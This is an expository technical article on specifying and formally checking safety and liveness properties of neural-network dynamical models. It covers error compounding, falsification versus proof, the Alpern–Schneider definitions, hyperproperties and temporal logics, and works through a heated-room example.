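# Specifying and checking safety and liveness properties of learned dynamical models

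## What a learned dynamical model is and why it is checked

A dynamical model is a rule for predicting how a system changes over time, such as where a robot arm will be in a tenth of a second or how warm a building will be in ten minutes. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules from physics. A learned dynamical model is a function, usually a neural network, that they fit to recorded data instead, mostly out of necessity. In their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out that accurate models of complex systems are often missing, and that existing models tend to be either simplified or too complicated to use.

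An engineer can inspect a physical equation term by term, but not a fitted network. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) classes learned components as black boxes, which people understand only by observing their inputs and outputs. Before using such a model to steer a vehicle, an engineer would want to know that no predicted trajectory hits a wall (a safety property: something bad never happens) and that every one reaches its destination (a liveness property: something good eventually happens). In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) write that most methods for planning robot motion with neural-network models lack formal safety guarantees.

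### States, trajectories and the closed loop

The state x is the list of numbers that describe the system at one moment, which for a car might be position, heading and speed. It should contain everything the next state depends on. A trajectory is the sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂, … that follows from a starting state. In discrete time, the learned model gives the next state, xₖ₊₁ = f̂(xₖ), where the hat marks a fitted function. In continuous time, it gives the rate of change, dx/dt = f̂(x), and the trajectory is the curve that solves this equation. Computer-controlled machines combine discrete and continuous time. Shen and Chou, for instance, consider a controller that picks an input at fixed intervals and holds it constant while the physical state keeps changing.

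A controller is a rule that picks an input u, such as heater power or steering angle, from the current state x. A model of the physical system alone, which engineers call the plant, has the form f̂(x, u). When the controller u = π(x) supplies the input, the next state depends only on the current one: xₖ₊₁ = f̂(xₖ, π(xₖ)). This combination is the closed loop. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) observe in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* that when both parts are neural networks, joining them end to end gives one larger network that represents the whole loop.

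Mazouz and colleagues also add noise, a random term vₖ with mean zero, so that xₖ₊₁ = f̂(xₖ) + vₖ. The same initial state can then lead to many trajectories, so instead of a yes-or-no answer they compute a lower bound on the probability that the state stays in the safe set for N steps. Abate distinguishes noise from ignorance about the system, because more data can improve the estimate of a poorly known parameter but cannot remove an external disturbance.

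### A heated room

Take a room with a heater and a thermostat. The state x is a single number, the room's deviation from the set temperature in degrees, so x = 2 means two degrees too warm. Suppose that fitting a very small network to recordings of the closed loop has produced

f̂(x) = 0.8x − 0.3·max(0, x − 1).

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. This network has one such unit, which subtracts 1 from the input and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output layer adds 0.8 times the input, which reaches it by a direct connection, to −0.3 times the unit's value. Up to x = 1 the unit is off and the map is 0.8x. Above 1 the unit is on and the map becomes 0.5x + 0.3, which cools an overheated room faster.

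The requirement has three parts. Starts satisfy |x| ≤ 2, a state with |x| ≥ 3 is unsafe, and the goal is to come within 0.5 of the set temperature and stay there. From the warmest start the model gives:

| Step k | State xₖ | ReLU unit max(0, xₖ − 1) | Next state 0.8xₖ − 0.3·unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.04 − 0.09 = 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.608 |
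| 4 | 0.608 | 0 | 0.4864 |

The trajectory enters the goal at step 5 and never leaves, because every later step multiplies the state by 0.8. The coldest start, x = −2, takes seven steps to reach the goal because the ReLU unit stays off throughout.

The walls of a real room store heat, so the room's next temperature depends on more than its present one. The model's state is a single number, the present temperature, which leaves out the walls. Any resulting discrepancy is part of the model's error.

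### Kinds of learned model

The heater network is the simplest kind of learned dynamical model, a one-step model, which takes the current state (and input, if there is one) and returns the next state. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) mainly uses a popular variant that returns the change in state, which the user adds to the current state. In that form, the heater network would return −0.2x − 0.3·max(0, x − 1).

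A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is the continuous-time counterpart. The network gives the rate of change, and a numerical solver integrates it from a starting time to a final time (*Interconnection and Damping Assignment Passivity-Based Control using Sparse Neural ODEs*, 2025). *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* (2026) adds a control input and explains that a residual network, whose layers each add a correction to their input, becomes a neural ODE as the step between layers shrinks to zero. A proof about such a model must also account for the solver's approximation error. Shen and Chou do this by carrying along an interval that encloses the error.

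A Gaussian process returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every point, and σ(x) grows with distance from the training data. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) relies on this property. A Gaussian process fitted to data from a room that was never more than half a degree off would have a large standard deviation at x = 2. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the band μ ± βσ contains the true function with high probability if the user has chosen a suitable kernel (the function that sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated) and tuned the width β. Lambert and colleagues note that Gaussian processes have not scaled as well as deep networks to many dimensions and large data sets.

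The fourth kind has a latent state. A camera image holds too many numbers to be a practical state, so an encoder network compresses each observation into a shorter vector z, and a second network predicts the next z. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) builds on such a model. Researchers often call these systems world models, though *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what the term covers. The entries of z have no physical units, so it is hard even to write down which states are unsafe.

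### How models serve control, and why small errors matter

In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and reward. Song and colleagues sort the uses of a learned model in this setting into three kinds. The model can generate synthetic experience for training the controller. A planner can also use the model when a decision is needed, trying out sequences of inputs in it and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. Finally, because a neural network is differentiable, the trainer can pass gradients back through the predicted trajectory to adjust the controller's weights. All three uses usually rely on chained predictions, in which each output becomes the next input.

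Chaining is where a small error can become a large one. Let ε bound the gap between the model's prediction and the real next state, and let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, a number such that inputs a distance d apart give outputs at most L·d apart. Write eₖ for the distance between predicted and real state after k steps. One more step magnifies the old gap by at most L and adds at most ε, so eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε. Starting from e₀ = 0 this gives

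eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

Song and colleagues state the bound in this form, and *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) proves by induction the version in which L belongs to the real system. The bound's growth over many steps depends mainly on whether L exceeds 1. The heater map has slopes 0.8 and 0.5, so L = 0.8, and the sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. With ε = 0.2 degrees, the predicted room temperature therefore always stays within one degree of the real one. With L = 1.2 and the same ε, the bound is about 1.5 degrees after five steps and 37 after twenty.

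These are worst cases, but Lambert and colleagues found the same pattern in measured errors. They trained networks on simulated linear systems with three state variables and varied the eigenvalue ρ, which sets how strongly the system damps or amplifies a disturbance. For clearly stable systems, the error levelled off after a short horizon. It grew quickly as ρ approached 1, and beyond 1 the predictions diverged too fast to plot. Across all their experiments, the system's dynamics mattered more than the details of training. The heater is therefore an easy case. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) treats L > 1 as normal for chaotic systems and for tasks where a robot makes and breaks contact with objects.

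Planning can make the problem worse. A planner searches for the sequence of inputs that scores best in the model, and some sequences score well only because the model predicts their effects incorrectly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this failure model exploitation. One remedy is to avoid chaining predictions. Song and colleagues train a network that maps the present latent state and a block of future inputs to the whole block of future states in a single call. The error at the end of the block is then the direct prediction's error, with no amplification, but *Beyond Myopic World Models* notes that for systems with L < 1 only experiments can show whether this is an improvement.

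### Three questions that are easily confused

Whether the model meets the requirement, whether the model is accurate, and whether the real system meets the requirement are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. In the heater example, the model reaches the goal from every allowed starting state. Suppose that in the real room the afternoon sun adds 0.2 degrees at every step, so that the real map is f̂(x) + 0.2. The model is never wrong by more than 0.2 degrees in one step, which an engineer might well accept. But from x = 2 the real room goes to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 and eventually settles one degree too warm, staying safe but never reaching the goal.

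A model can also violate a requirement that the real system meets. Suppose the real room follows 0.99x, returning very slowly to the set temperature, and the fitted model is 1.01x. On the allowed starts the one-step error is at most 0.04 degrees, a fifth of what it was in the sunny room. Yet the model's trajectory from x = 2 rises slowly and becomes unsafe after 41 steps, while the real room always stays safe and eventually reaches the goal. Accuracy scores do not reveal either mismatch, because they usually average over recorded transitions, while the requirement covers every start and every later step. Applying a proof about the model to the real system requires a bound on the model's error that holds throughout a stated region.

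### Proof, testing and the search for counterexamples

Even for the model alone, methods of checking differ in how much they can establish. Testing means simulating the model from some starting states and looking at what happens. Falsification is a directed search for a starting state that violates the requirement. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe it as effective at finding bugs, but failing to find a violation does not guarantee that none exists. Formal verification aims to prove that the requirement holds for all executions.

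Three more ReLU units are enough to make the difference visible. Add to the heater network the term

440·max(0, x − 1.50) − 880·max(0, x − 1.505) + 440·max(0, x − 1.51).

This term is zero everywhere except between 1.50 and 1.51, where it spikes to 2.2. A tester who starts a simulation at every hundredth of a degree from −2 to 2 runs 401 simulations, and all of them pass because both edges of the spike fall exactly on tested values and no later state lands inside it. From x = 1.505, the next state is 1.0525 + 2.2 = 3.2525, which is unsafe. Training on sensible data would be unlikely to produce such unusual weights, but a proof must still rule out the spike, and testing at any fixed spacing can miss a spike narrower than the spacing.

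A checking method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if it finds a proof whenever the property is true. Many practical methods give up completeness to keep soundness. For example, a crude but sound check on the original heater bounds each term separately. For |x| ≤ 2, the term 0.8x lies between −1.6 and 1.6, and −0.3·max(0, x − 1) lies between −0.3 and 0, so the next state lies between −1.9 and 1.6. This is enough to show that no trajectory ever leaves |x| ≤ 2. The bound is loose because the extremes −1.6 and −0.3 never occur at the same x; the true range is −1.6 to 1.3. If the requirement were |x| ≤ 1.8 after one step, the check would fail to prove it even though it is true. Samari and colleagues note the same limitation for barrier certificates, which are functions that separate the starting states from the unsafe states. Failing to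 find one does not show whether the system is safe.

### Indirect and direct methods

Samari and colleagues use the term "indirect" for methods that fit f̂ and then prove something about it. Anyone with the weights has the exact formula for f̂, however opaque, and can reason about every state without running the plant. However, a result proved for the model may not hold for the plant. Samari and colleagues regard the mismatch between the two as hard to quantify, and see good fitting procedures mainly for linear systems and some special classes of nonlinear ones. Direct methods skip the model and draw conclusions from recorded data. They must then account for states that the recordings do not contain, and the survey groups them by what they assume about those states.

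Statistical guarantees assume only that the samples are independent draws from one distribution. For a convex search over v adjustable coefficients, the survey gives a sufficient number of samples, N ≥ (2/r)(ln(1/c) + v + 1). With that many samples, the conditions that the search imposes fail on at most a fraction r of states, unless the draw was unlucky, which has probability at most c. For five coefficients, r = 1% and c = one in a million, the formula gives 3,964 samples. Cutting c to one in ten billion raises this only to 5,806, but cutting r to 0.1% raises it tenfold. No finite number of samples brings r to zero. The spike in the altered heater makes about 0.03% of the starts unsafe, so a 1% guarantee can hold despite it. The probability in these guarantees comes from the sampling and would exist even if the plant had no noise, so Samari and colleagues keep it separate from the probability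 that a noisy system misbehaves.

Other direct methods assume a known Lipschitz constant and collect data on a grid. If the constant is 0.8 and every start lies within 0.005 degrees of a sampled one, its next state lies within 0.004 degrees of a recorded one, and 401 measurements are enough for a proof about one step. With the spike, the constant is about 440 and the margin grows to 2.2 degrees. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on the constant, which must be known even though the system is not. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 401 points per variable, six variables need more than 10¹⁵ measurements. Both the statistical and the grid-based methods have to restart the system many times, so the survey considers them suited mainly to simulators. This removes much of their advantage, because a guarantee from simulator data applies to the simulator,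 which is itself a model.

Methods that assume a known structure need much less data. A noise-free linear system with one state and one input, x⁺ = ax + bu, has two unknown numbers, and two sufficiently different transitions from a single experiment determine both. Anything proved from those data then holds for the plant itself, as long as the assumed structure is right. Data can also fit a wrong structure. Heater recordings from a room that never gets more than one degree too warm fit x⁺ = 0.8x perfectly, but at x = 2 that line predicts 1.6, while the map with the ReLU unit gives 1.3.

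## Safety and liveness as kinds of requirement on trajectories

The heater's requirement is that the room must never be three degrees off the set temperature and must eventually settle within half a degree of it. The names for these two kinds of demand, safety and liveness, come from computer science. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) wanted to prove programs correct when several processes run at once and can take turns in too many orders to test. He separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In his main example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. One safety property is that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program finishes when its input is correct.

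Lamport (2024) explains in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that he was generalising from earlier proofs that an ordinary program stops and that it stops only with the right answer. Few multiprocess programs are supposed to stop, so he needed requirements that make sense for a run without an end, such as that of a heating controller. He took the names "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, a kind of diagram for concurrent processes, where they mean something else. Lamport later gave a rigorous definition of safety, in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave one of liveness in 1985.

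### The two definitions

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A trajectory is such a sequence. A property is the set of sequences that meet a requirement, and a system has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set.

Let Inf be the set of all infinite sequences of states and Fin the set of all finite ones. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ, and αβ for the finite sequence α followed by the infinite sequence β. Then:

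- P is a safety property if, for every σ in Inf: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0 ∀β ∈ Inf: σᵢβ ∉ P.
- P is a liveness property if: ∀α ∈ Fin ∃β ∈ Inf: αβ ∈ P.

A requirement is a safety property if every trajectory that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) split this into two conditions on the bad event, that an observer can detect it in finite time and that no later event can remedy it. For example, the heater network with the spike produces the trajectory 1.505, 3.2525, …, which breaks the rule against being three degrees off at its second state, and no later cooling changes that.

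A requirement is a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps can be continued so that the requirement is met. Alpern and Schneider quote Cicero alongside the definition: "While there's life there's hope." Suppose the requirement is that a room's temperature error eventually comes within half a degree. Even if the room has been two degrees too warm for a million steps, the errors could still continue 0, 0, 0, … and meet it. Some liveness properties, such as "within half a degree infinitely often", are not fulfilled at any single step.

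Both definitions carry over to continuous time if "the first i states" becomes "the curve up to time t".

Alpern and Schneider argue that no definition of liveness could reasonably be wider. A wider one would admit a requirement that becomes impossible to meet after some finite stretch. That stretch would be a bad event, so the requirement would be partly a safety property. They also considered narrower definitions, including one under which any sequence that meets the requirement must still meet it after any finite stretch is added to the front. The requirement "whenever the room drops below −1, it later comes back within half a degree" fails this test. A room that stays at 0.8 forever meets the requirement, because it never drops below −1, but the sequence −1.5, 0.8, 0.8, … does not. Alpern and Schneider kept the wider definition because the requirement is plainly that something good eventually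 happens.

### Closed and dense sets

The definitions can be understood geometrically. Let the distance between two different sequences be 1/2ⁱ, where i is the number of opening states on which they agree. Two sequences are then close if they agree on many opening states. This distance does not measure closeness in temperature. Heater trajectories starting at 2 and 2.001 degrees never differ by more than a thousandth of a degree, yet they are at distance 1 because their first states differ.

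In this space the safety properties are exactly the closed sets, which are the sets that contain the limit of every convergent sequence of their members. The set of trajectories that are never three degrees off is closed, because each state of a limit also occurs in some member of the sequence, and no member is ever three degrees off. The set of trajectories that reach the goal is not closed. A trajectory that stays at 2 for n steps and then jumps to 0 for good reaches the goal whatever n is, but as n grows these trajectories converge to the one that stays at 2 forever, which does not reach it.

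The liveness properties are exactly the dense sets, those with a member arbitrarily close to every point. This means that for any finite opening of a trajectory, some sequence with the same opening meets the requirement. The only set that is both closed and dense is the whole space, so the only requirement that is both a safety and a liveness property is the one that every sequence meets. Alpern and Schneider credit this picture to Gordon Plotkin. They take its simplicity as a sign that the definitions capture a real distinction, but concede that nobody can prove a formal definition of "good thing" correct.

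### Every requirement is a safety part and a liveness part

Most practical requirements are neither pure safety nor pure liveness, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every one is a combination of the two. Their proof uses the topology, but the same argument works directly with sequences. For any property P, let C be the set of sequences whose every finite prefix has some continuation in P, and let L be the set of sequences that are in P or outside C. Then C is a safety property, L is a liveness property, and P is their intersection.

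1. C contains P, because a sequence in P is itself an acceptable continuation of each of its opening stretches.
2. C is a safety property. If σ is outside C, some opening stretch α of σ has no continuation in P. Every other sequence that begins with α has the same hopeless opening, so it is outside C too.
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite stretch α. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, every continuation of α lies outside C, and so in L.
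4. P is exactly what C and L have in common. A sequence in C can belong to L only by being in P. Conversely, every sequence in P is in C by step 1 and in L by construction.

Engineers call a common requirement of this mixed kind reach-while-avoid. For example, the room must come within half a degree of the set temperature without first being three degrees off. C consists of the sequences that stay less than three degrees off until they reach the goal, or forever if they never reach it. The construction makes L "meets the whole requirement, or is three degrees off before reaching the goal". The split is not unique, because combining C with the simpler liveness property "reaches the goal" also gives the whole requirement. L is the weakest property that does this, and the natural choice is often stronger.

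The conjunction of two safety properties is always a safety property, but the conjunction of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property. For example, "settle at 0 for good" and "settle at 1 for good" are both liveness properties, but no sequence meets both. Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness for this reason. The same pair also gives an odd theorem, that every property is the conjunction of two liveness properties. For example, "never three degrees off" holds exactly when both "never three degrees off, or eventually 0 for good" and "never three degrees off, or eventually 1 for good" hold. The theorem doesn't help prove that a system has a given property.

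### Two kinds of proof

The split into C and L helps because the two parts need different kinds of proof. As Clarkson and Schneider report, Alpern and Schneider showed in 1987 that safety corresponds to invariance and liveness to well-foundedness. To prove safety, one finds a set of states that includes every initial state and the successor of each of its members, but no unsafe state. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that decreases at every step until the goal is reached and takes values in an order with no infinite descent, such as the non-negative integers. The positive real numbers don't work because a sequence such as 1, ½, ¼, … can decrease forever.

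For a deterministic model, this loses nothing. If the model is safe, the set of states it can reach from its starting states is itself an invariant of the right kind. If every starting state leads to the goal, the number of steps remaining is a whole number that falls by one at each step. A proof of the right form therefore exists whenever the property is true, although the set or the count may be too complicated to write down. Barrier certificates and ranking functions are ways of finding simpler ones.

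Some safety requirements concern the past as well as the present state. Suppose that once the room has come within half a degree of its target, it must never again be more than one degree off. At x = 1.2, the temperature alone does not show whether the room has broken this rule. Lamport claimed in 1977 that extra variables turn any safety property into an invariant. Here the extra variable is a marker b that starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 when the room first comes within half a degree. The requirement is then that no state has b = 1 and a temperature more than one degree off. A step counter can similarly turn a deadline into an invariant.

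### Sorting the requirements on the heater

| Requirement | Finite stretch that breaks it for good | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Never three degrees off | Any stretch that contains such a state | Safety |
| Within half a degree by step 10 | Eleven states, x₀ to x₁₀, all outside the goal | Safety |
| Within half a degree at some step | None | Liveness |
| Within half a degree from some step onwards | None | Liveness |
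| Converges to the set temperature | None | Liveness |
| Reaches half a degree without being three degrees off before | Three degrees off before the goal; but 2, 2, 2, … breaks it too, and no finite stretch of that does | Both parts |

A deadline for reaching a goal is a safety requirement, though people often classify it as liveness because reaching a goal sounds like a good event. Missing the deadline is a bad event that occurs at a definite step, and no later success undoes it. The heater model meets the deadline of step 10 but would miss a deadline of step 6. From the coldest start, its states through step 6 are −2, −1.6, −1.28, −1.024, −0.819, −0.655 and −0.524, all outside the goal, and these seven states are enough to refute the requirement. Lamport's definition of safety assumed that repeating a state does not affect whether a requirement holds, and a deadline counted in steps breaks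 that assumption. Alpern and Schneider's definition does not need the assumption, so it covers deadlines directly.

"Reach it and stay" is a liveness property, as in the table, if the room may enter and leave the goal several times before it settles there. If the room must stay from its first arrival, the requirement also has a safety part, because leaving the goal is then a violation that nothing later can repair. The heater model meets both versions, since its trajectories never leave the goal once they are inside.

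A trajectory converges if, for every tolerance, it eventually stays within that tolerance of its limit, but it need not ever reach the limit. From any start other than 0, the heater model gets arbitrarily close to the set temperature but never equals it. The model therefore fails the liveness property "reaches exactly 0" from almost every start, although it converges from all of them.

A broken safety property always has a finite counterexample, which an engineer can replay and check state by state. No finite run is a counterexample to a liveness property, so a finite simulation alone cannot show that one is broken. For example, suppose the slow room follows 0.99x and the sunny room follows f̂(x) + 0.2, both from x = 2. After 100 steps, the slow room is still 0.73 degrees too warm and the sunny room is one degree too warm. The slow room reaches the goal at step 138 and the sunny room never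 does, but the 100 recorded temperatures alone don't rule out a later drop in the sunny room.

The violation can be proved from the map. For any x ≥ 1, the sunny room's next state is 0.5x + 0.5, which is also at least 1. The states from 1 upwards therefore form an invariant set that does not contain the goal, so a trajectory that enters this set never reaches the goal. This proof is finite, but it relies on the map, and a finite recording alone cannot prove the violation. Falsification tools can therefore test a liveness property only by replacing it with a deadline, and a missed deadline does not refute the original requirement.

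### Why the classification leaves the model out

The definitions cover all sequences of states, including ones that no heater could produce. For example, they include sequences in which a state of 2 is followed by 0, 0, 0, …, although the model never jumps from 2 to 0. Admitting only trajectories of the model under study may seem more sensible.

If the definitions considered only trajectories that the model can produce, neither would usefully classify requirements on a deterministic model. The first state fixes the whole trajectory, so any violation would be certain from the start, and every property would be a safety property. A requirement would be a liveness property if every stretch of trajectory the model produces had an acceptable continuation. Each stretch has only one continuation, so this would just mean that the model meets the requirement. One would therefore have to verify a requirement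 to learn whether it is a liveness property, and the answer could change whenever someone refitted the network.

Clarkson and Schneider give a real example of this dependence. They analyse a secrecy requirement that belongs to their version of the safety class if the classification covers only deterministic machines, but not if it covers all systems. When the classification covers all sequences, the requirement alone determines its kind, so an engineer can choose the method of proof before training a model.

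### Requirements on many trajectories at once

Every requirement so far can be judged one trajectory at a time. Some engineering requirements apply instead to the whole set of a system's trajectories, and *Hyperproperties* calls these hyperproperties. A property is a set of trajectories, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, each representing a system that the requirement allows. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives the example of a robot that must take the shortest route. Whether a route is the shortest depends on which other routes exist.

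For control, the most important case is Lyapunov stability. An equilibrium is a state that the system does not leave by itself, such as 0 for the heater. It is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory that starts within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. Because a single δ must work for all nearby starting states, the definition compares trajectories with one another. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* mentions earlier work that states stability requirements as hyperproperties, and a short argument shows that stability cannot be expressed as an ordinary property.

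No set P of trajectories expresses stability, in the sense that 0 is stable exactly when all of a system's trajectories lie in P. Suppose such a P exists. For the map 2x, 0 is not stable, because every trajectory that starts elsewhere diverges. Take one of these trajectories, a, 2a, 4a, …, with a > 0, and define a second map that equals x/2 for |x| ≤ a/2, equals 2x for |x| ≥ a, and is linear on each interval in between. For the second map 0 is stable, since any state within a/2 of 0 halves at each step, so all of this map's trajectories lie in P, including a, 2a, 4a, …. The same construction works for every other trajectory of 2x. All of them therefore lie in P, which contradicts the fact that 0 is not stable for 2x.

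No finite number of recorded runs can refute stability either, as long as 0 is a fixed point. Some interval around 0 contains no other recorded state, so a map that halves every state in that interval and agrees with the recordings elsewhere is stable.

Other hyperproperties are easier to check. One example is the requirement that two trajectories starting at most 0.1 degrees apart stay at most 0.1 degrees apart. A pair of finite trajectories can refute this. Clarkson and Schneider prove that whenever a fixed number k of finite trajectories are always enough to refute a requirement, it is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. For two copies of the heater, the state is a pair (x, y). Each step multiplies the gap between x and y by at most 0.8, so the set of pairs with |x − y| ≤ 0.1 is invariant, which proves the requirement. *Verification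 of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) treats a related requirement, robustness to the initial state, on a physical system.

Probabilistic requirements also concern the whole set of trajectories. Suppose random noise disturbs the heater, and the chance of being three degrees off within 1,000 steps must be at most 1%. A single trajectory can neither violate nor satisfy this requirement, whether or not it gets three degrees off. Clarkson and Schneider make the same distinction for response times: an average of at most one second within each run is a property, but the same limit on the average over all runs is a hyperproperty. Wang (2019), in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, counts sensitivity to modelling errors among the requirements that only hyperproperties can specify, because it involves comparing runs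 under different parameter values. The lower bounds that Mazouz and colleagues compute on the probability of staying safe also concern the whole set, although staying safe is itself an ordinary safety property.

### Is "eventually" any use without a deadline?

Liveness can be useful even when a requirement has a deadline, because for many models "eventually" already implies one. An engineer could otherwise object that liveness is unnecessary, since every real requirement has a deadline. For example, a room must become comfortable within a set time, not just eventually. Adding the deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, and any violation of a safety property has a finite counterexample.

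Suppose the model f̂ is continuous, the set K of initial states is closed and bounded, and the goal G is open, meaning each point of G has a small ball around it that lies within G. If every trajectory from K enters G at some step, then there is a number N such that every trajectory from K enters G by step N.

To prove this, let Uₖ be the set of states from which the model is in G after exactly k steps. Applying f̂ k times is a continuous operation, and the states that a continuous operation sends into an open set form an open set, so each Uₖ is open. By assumption, every start lies in at least one of the sets U₀, U₁, U₂, …, so together they cover K. Since K is closed and bounded, the Heine–Borel theorem implies that finitely many of these sets already cover it. Let N be the largest index among them.

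For the heater with the goal |x| < 0.5, U₀ runs from −0.5 to 0.5, U₄ from −1.22 to 1.35, U₅ from −1.53 to 2.11 and U₇ from −2.38 to 6.63. U₇ contains every starting point from −2 to 2, so N = 7. A ReLU network is always continuous, so the theorem covers most learned models, as long as the controller does not switch abruptly.

The map 2x shows that all three assumptions are necessary. Let the starts be 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the goal x > 0.9. The start 0 never reaches the goal, and the start 1/2ⁿ needs n steps, so there is no common deadline. Any one of three changes makes every start reach the goal: removing 0 from the starts, adding 0 to the goal, or making the controller send 0 straight to 1. There is still no common deadline after any of these changes, because 1/2ⁿ still needs n steps. The first change leaves a set of starts that is not closed, the second gives a goal that is not open, and the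 third makes the map discontinuous.

So the objection is partly right. Under these conditions, a proof that every start reaches the goal also proves that some deadline N holds. But the theorem doesn't give a value for N. For the room that follows 0.99x, it is 138 steps from x = 2, and for one that follows 0.999x, it is 1,386. A user who needs the room comfortable by step 10 has to check that deadline separately.

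The unbounded version can also be easier to check. Checking a deadline of 138 steps directly requires following the model through up to 138 chained copies of the network, whereas a well-founded argument requires checking only a single step. If the quantity falls by at least a fixed amount at each step, the argument also gives a deadline. This deadline may be later than necessary, but nobody has to guess it in advance.

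A requirement to eventually stay in a goal region is harder to replace with a deadline than a requirement to reach it. Suppose a robot changes its heading θ by ½(1 − cos θ) radians at every step. At θ = 0 it does not turn, and from any other heading it keeps turning in one direction and converges to 0 from the far side. A robot that starts 0.01 radians past 0 takes roughly 400 steps to move away and come back round, and one that starts 0.001 radians past 0 takes roughly 4,000. Every trajectory therefore eventually stays within half a radian of 0, but no single deadline for staying there works for every starting heading. Heading 0 is also not stable, because some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to it still go all the way round.

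## Writing the requirement in a form a program can check

An engineer might write that the heated room must never be three degrees off the set temperature and must settle within half a degree of it. Before a program can check this requirement, someone has to decide which starting temperatures it covers, how long "never" lasts, and what counts as settling. The sets of starting, unsafe and goal states already defined for the heater answer part of this. But "never" and "settle" concern the order of events, which sets of states cannot express, so a formula also needs operators for time.

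### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for describing what concurrent programs must do. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, which are true or false of a single state. For the heater, let u mean "at least three degrees off" and g mean "within half a degree". Formulas combine propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (implies), and with operators that look ahead from the current step k:

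- □φ, "always φ": φ holds at step k and at every later step.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ": φ holds at step k or at some later step.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ holds at some step j ≥ k, and φ holds at every step from k to j − 1.
- ○φ, "next φ": φ holds at step k + 1.

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0, and a model satisfies it if every trajectory from the starting states does. The heater's requirement is □¬u ∧ ◇□g, and reach-while-avoid is ¬u U g. ◇□g requires the room to eventually reach the goal and stay there, while □◇g allows it to leave as long as it always returns.

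LTL cannot express some requirements, such as convergence to the set temperature. A formula uses finitely many propositions, which have only finitely many combinations of true and false, so infinitely many of the states 1, ½, ⅓, … share one combination. If the set temperature is 0, a trajectory that moves through those states in order converges to it, and a trajectory that stays at one of them forever does not. Every formula over these propositions has the same truth value on both.

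### Formulas for trajectories that end

LTL describes infinite sequences, but a simulation stops after finitely many steps. LTLf uses the same syntax for finite sequences, so "always" means "until the last step". This changes the meaning of some formulas. De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that on a finite sequence, □◇g and ◇□g both mean that the last state is in the goal. The temperatures 2, 0.4, 2, 0.4 therefore satisfy ◇□g, even though the room has not settled. For the heater, ◇g ∧ □(g ⇒ □g) is closer to what the engineer means: the room reaches the goal and then stays there until the recording ends.

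Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, use LTLf for learned models with noise. They assign each region of interest in the state space a proposition that is true exactly when the state is in that region. Under their definition, a path satisfies a formula if some prefix of the path does. The formula □¬u alone would therefore hold for any path whose first state is safe, because that state is itself a prefix. They state the requirement to stay in a safe set separately from the formula.

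### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, replaces propositions with inequalities on real numbers and attaches time intervals to the operators. □[a,b]φ means that φ holds at all times from a to b units after the present, and ◇[a,b]φ means that it holds at some time in that interval. Time can be continuous, but for the heater one step can serve as the unit. The interval can be unbounded, so an engineer does not have to set a deadline.

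| Language | The heater's requirement |
|---|---|
| Sets of states | Starts −2 ≤ x ≤ 2; unsafe x ≤ −3 or x ≥ 3; goal −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5; "never" and "settle" left in words |
| LTL | □¬u ∧ ◇□g |
| LTLf | □¬u ∧ ◇g ∧ □(g ⇒ □g) |
| STL | □[0,10](−3 < x < 3) ∧ ◇[0,7]□[0,3](−0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5) |

The STL version is the most specific. The room must stay less than three degrees off target for ten steps, and at some step no later than step 7 it must be within half a degree of the target and remain there for three more steps.

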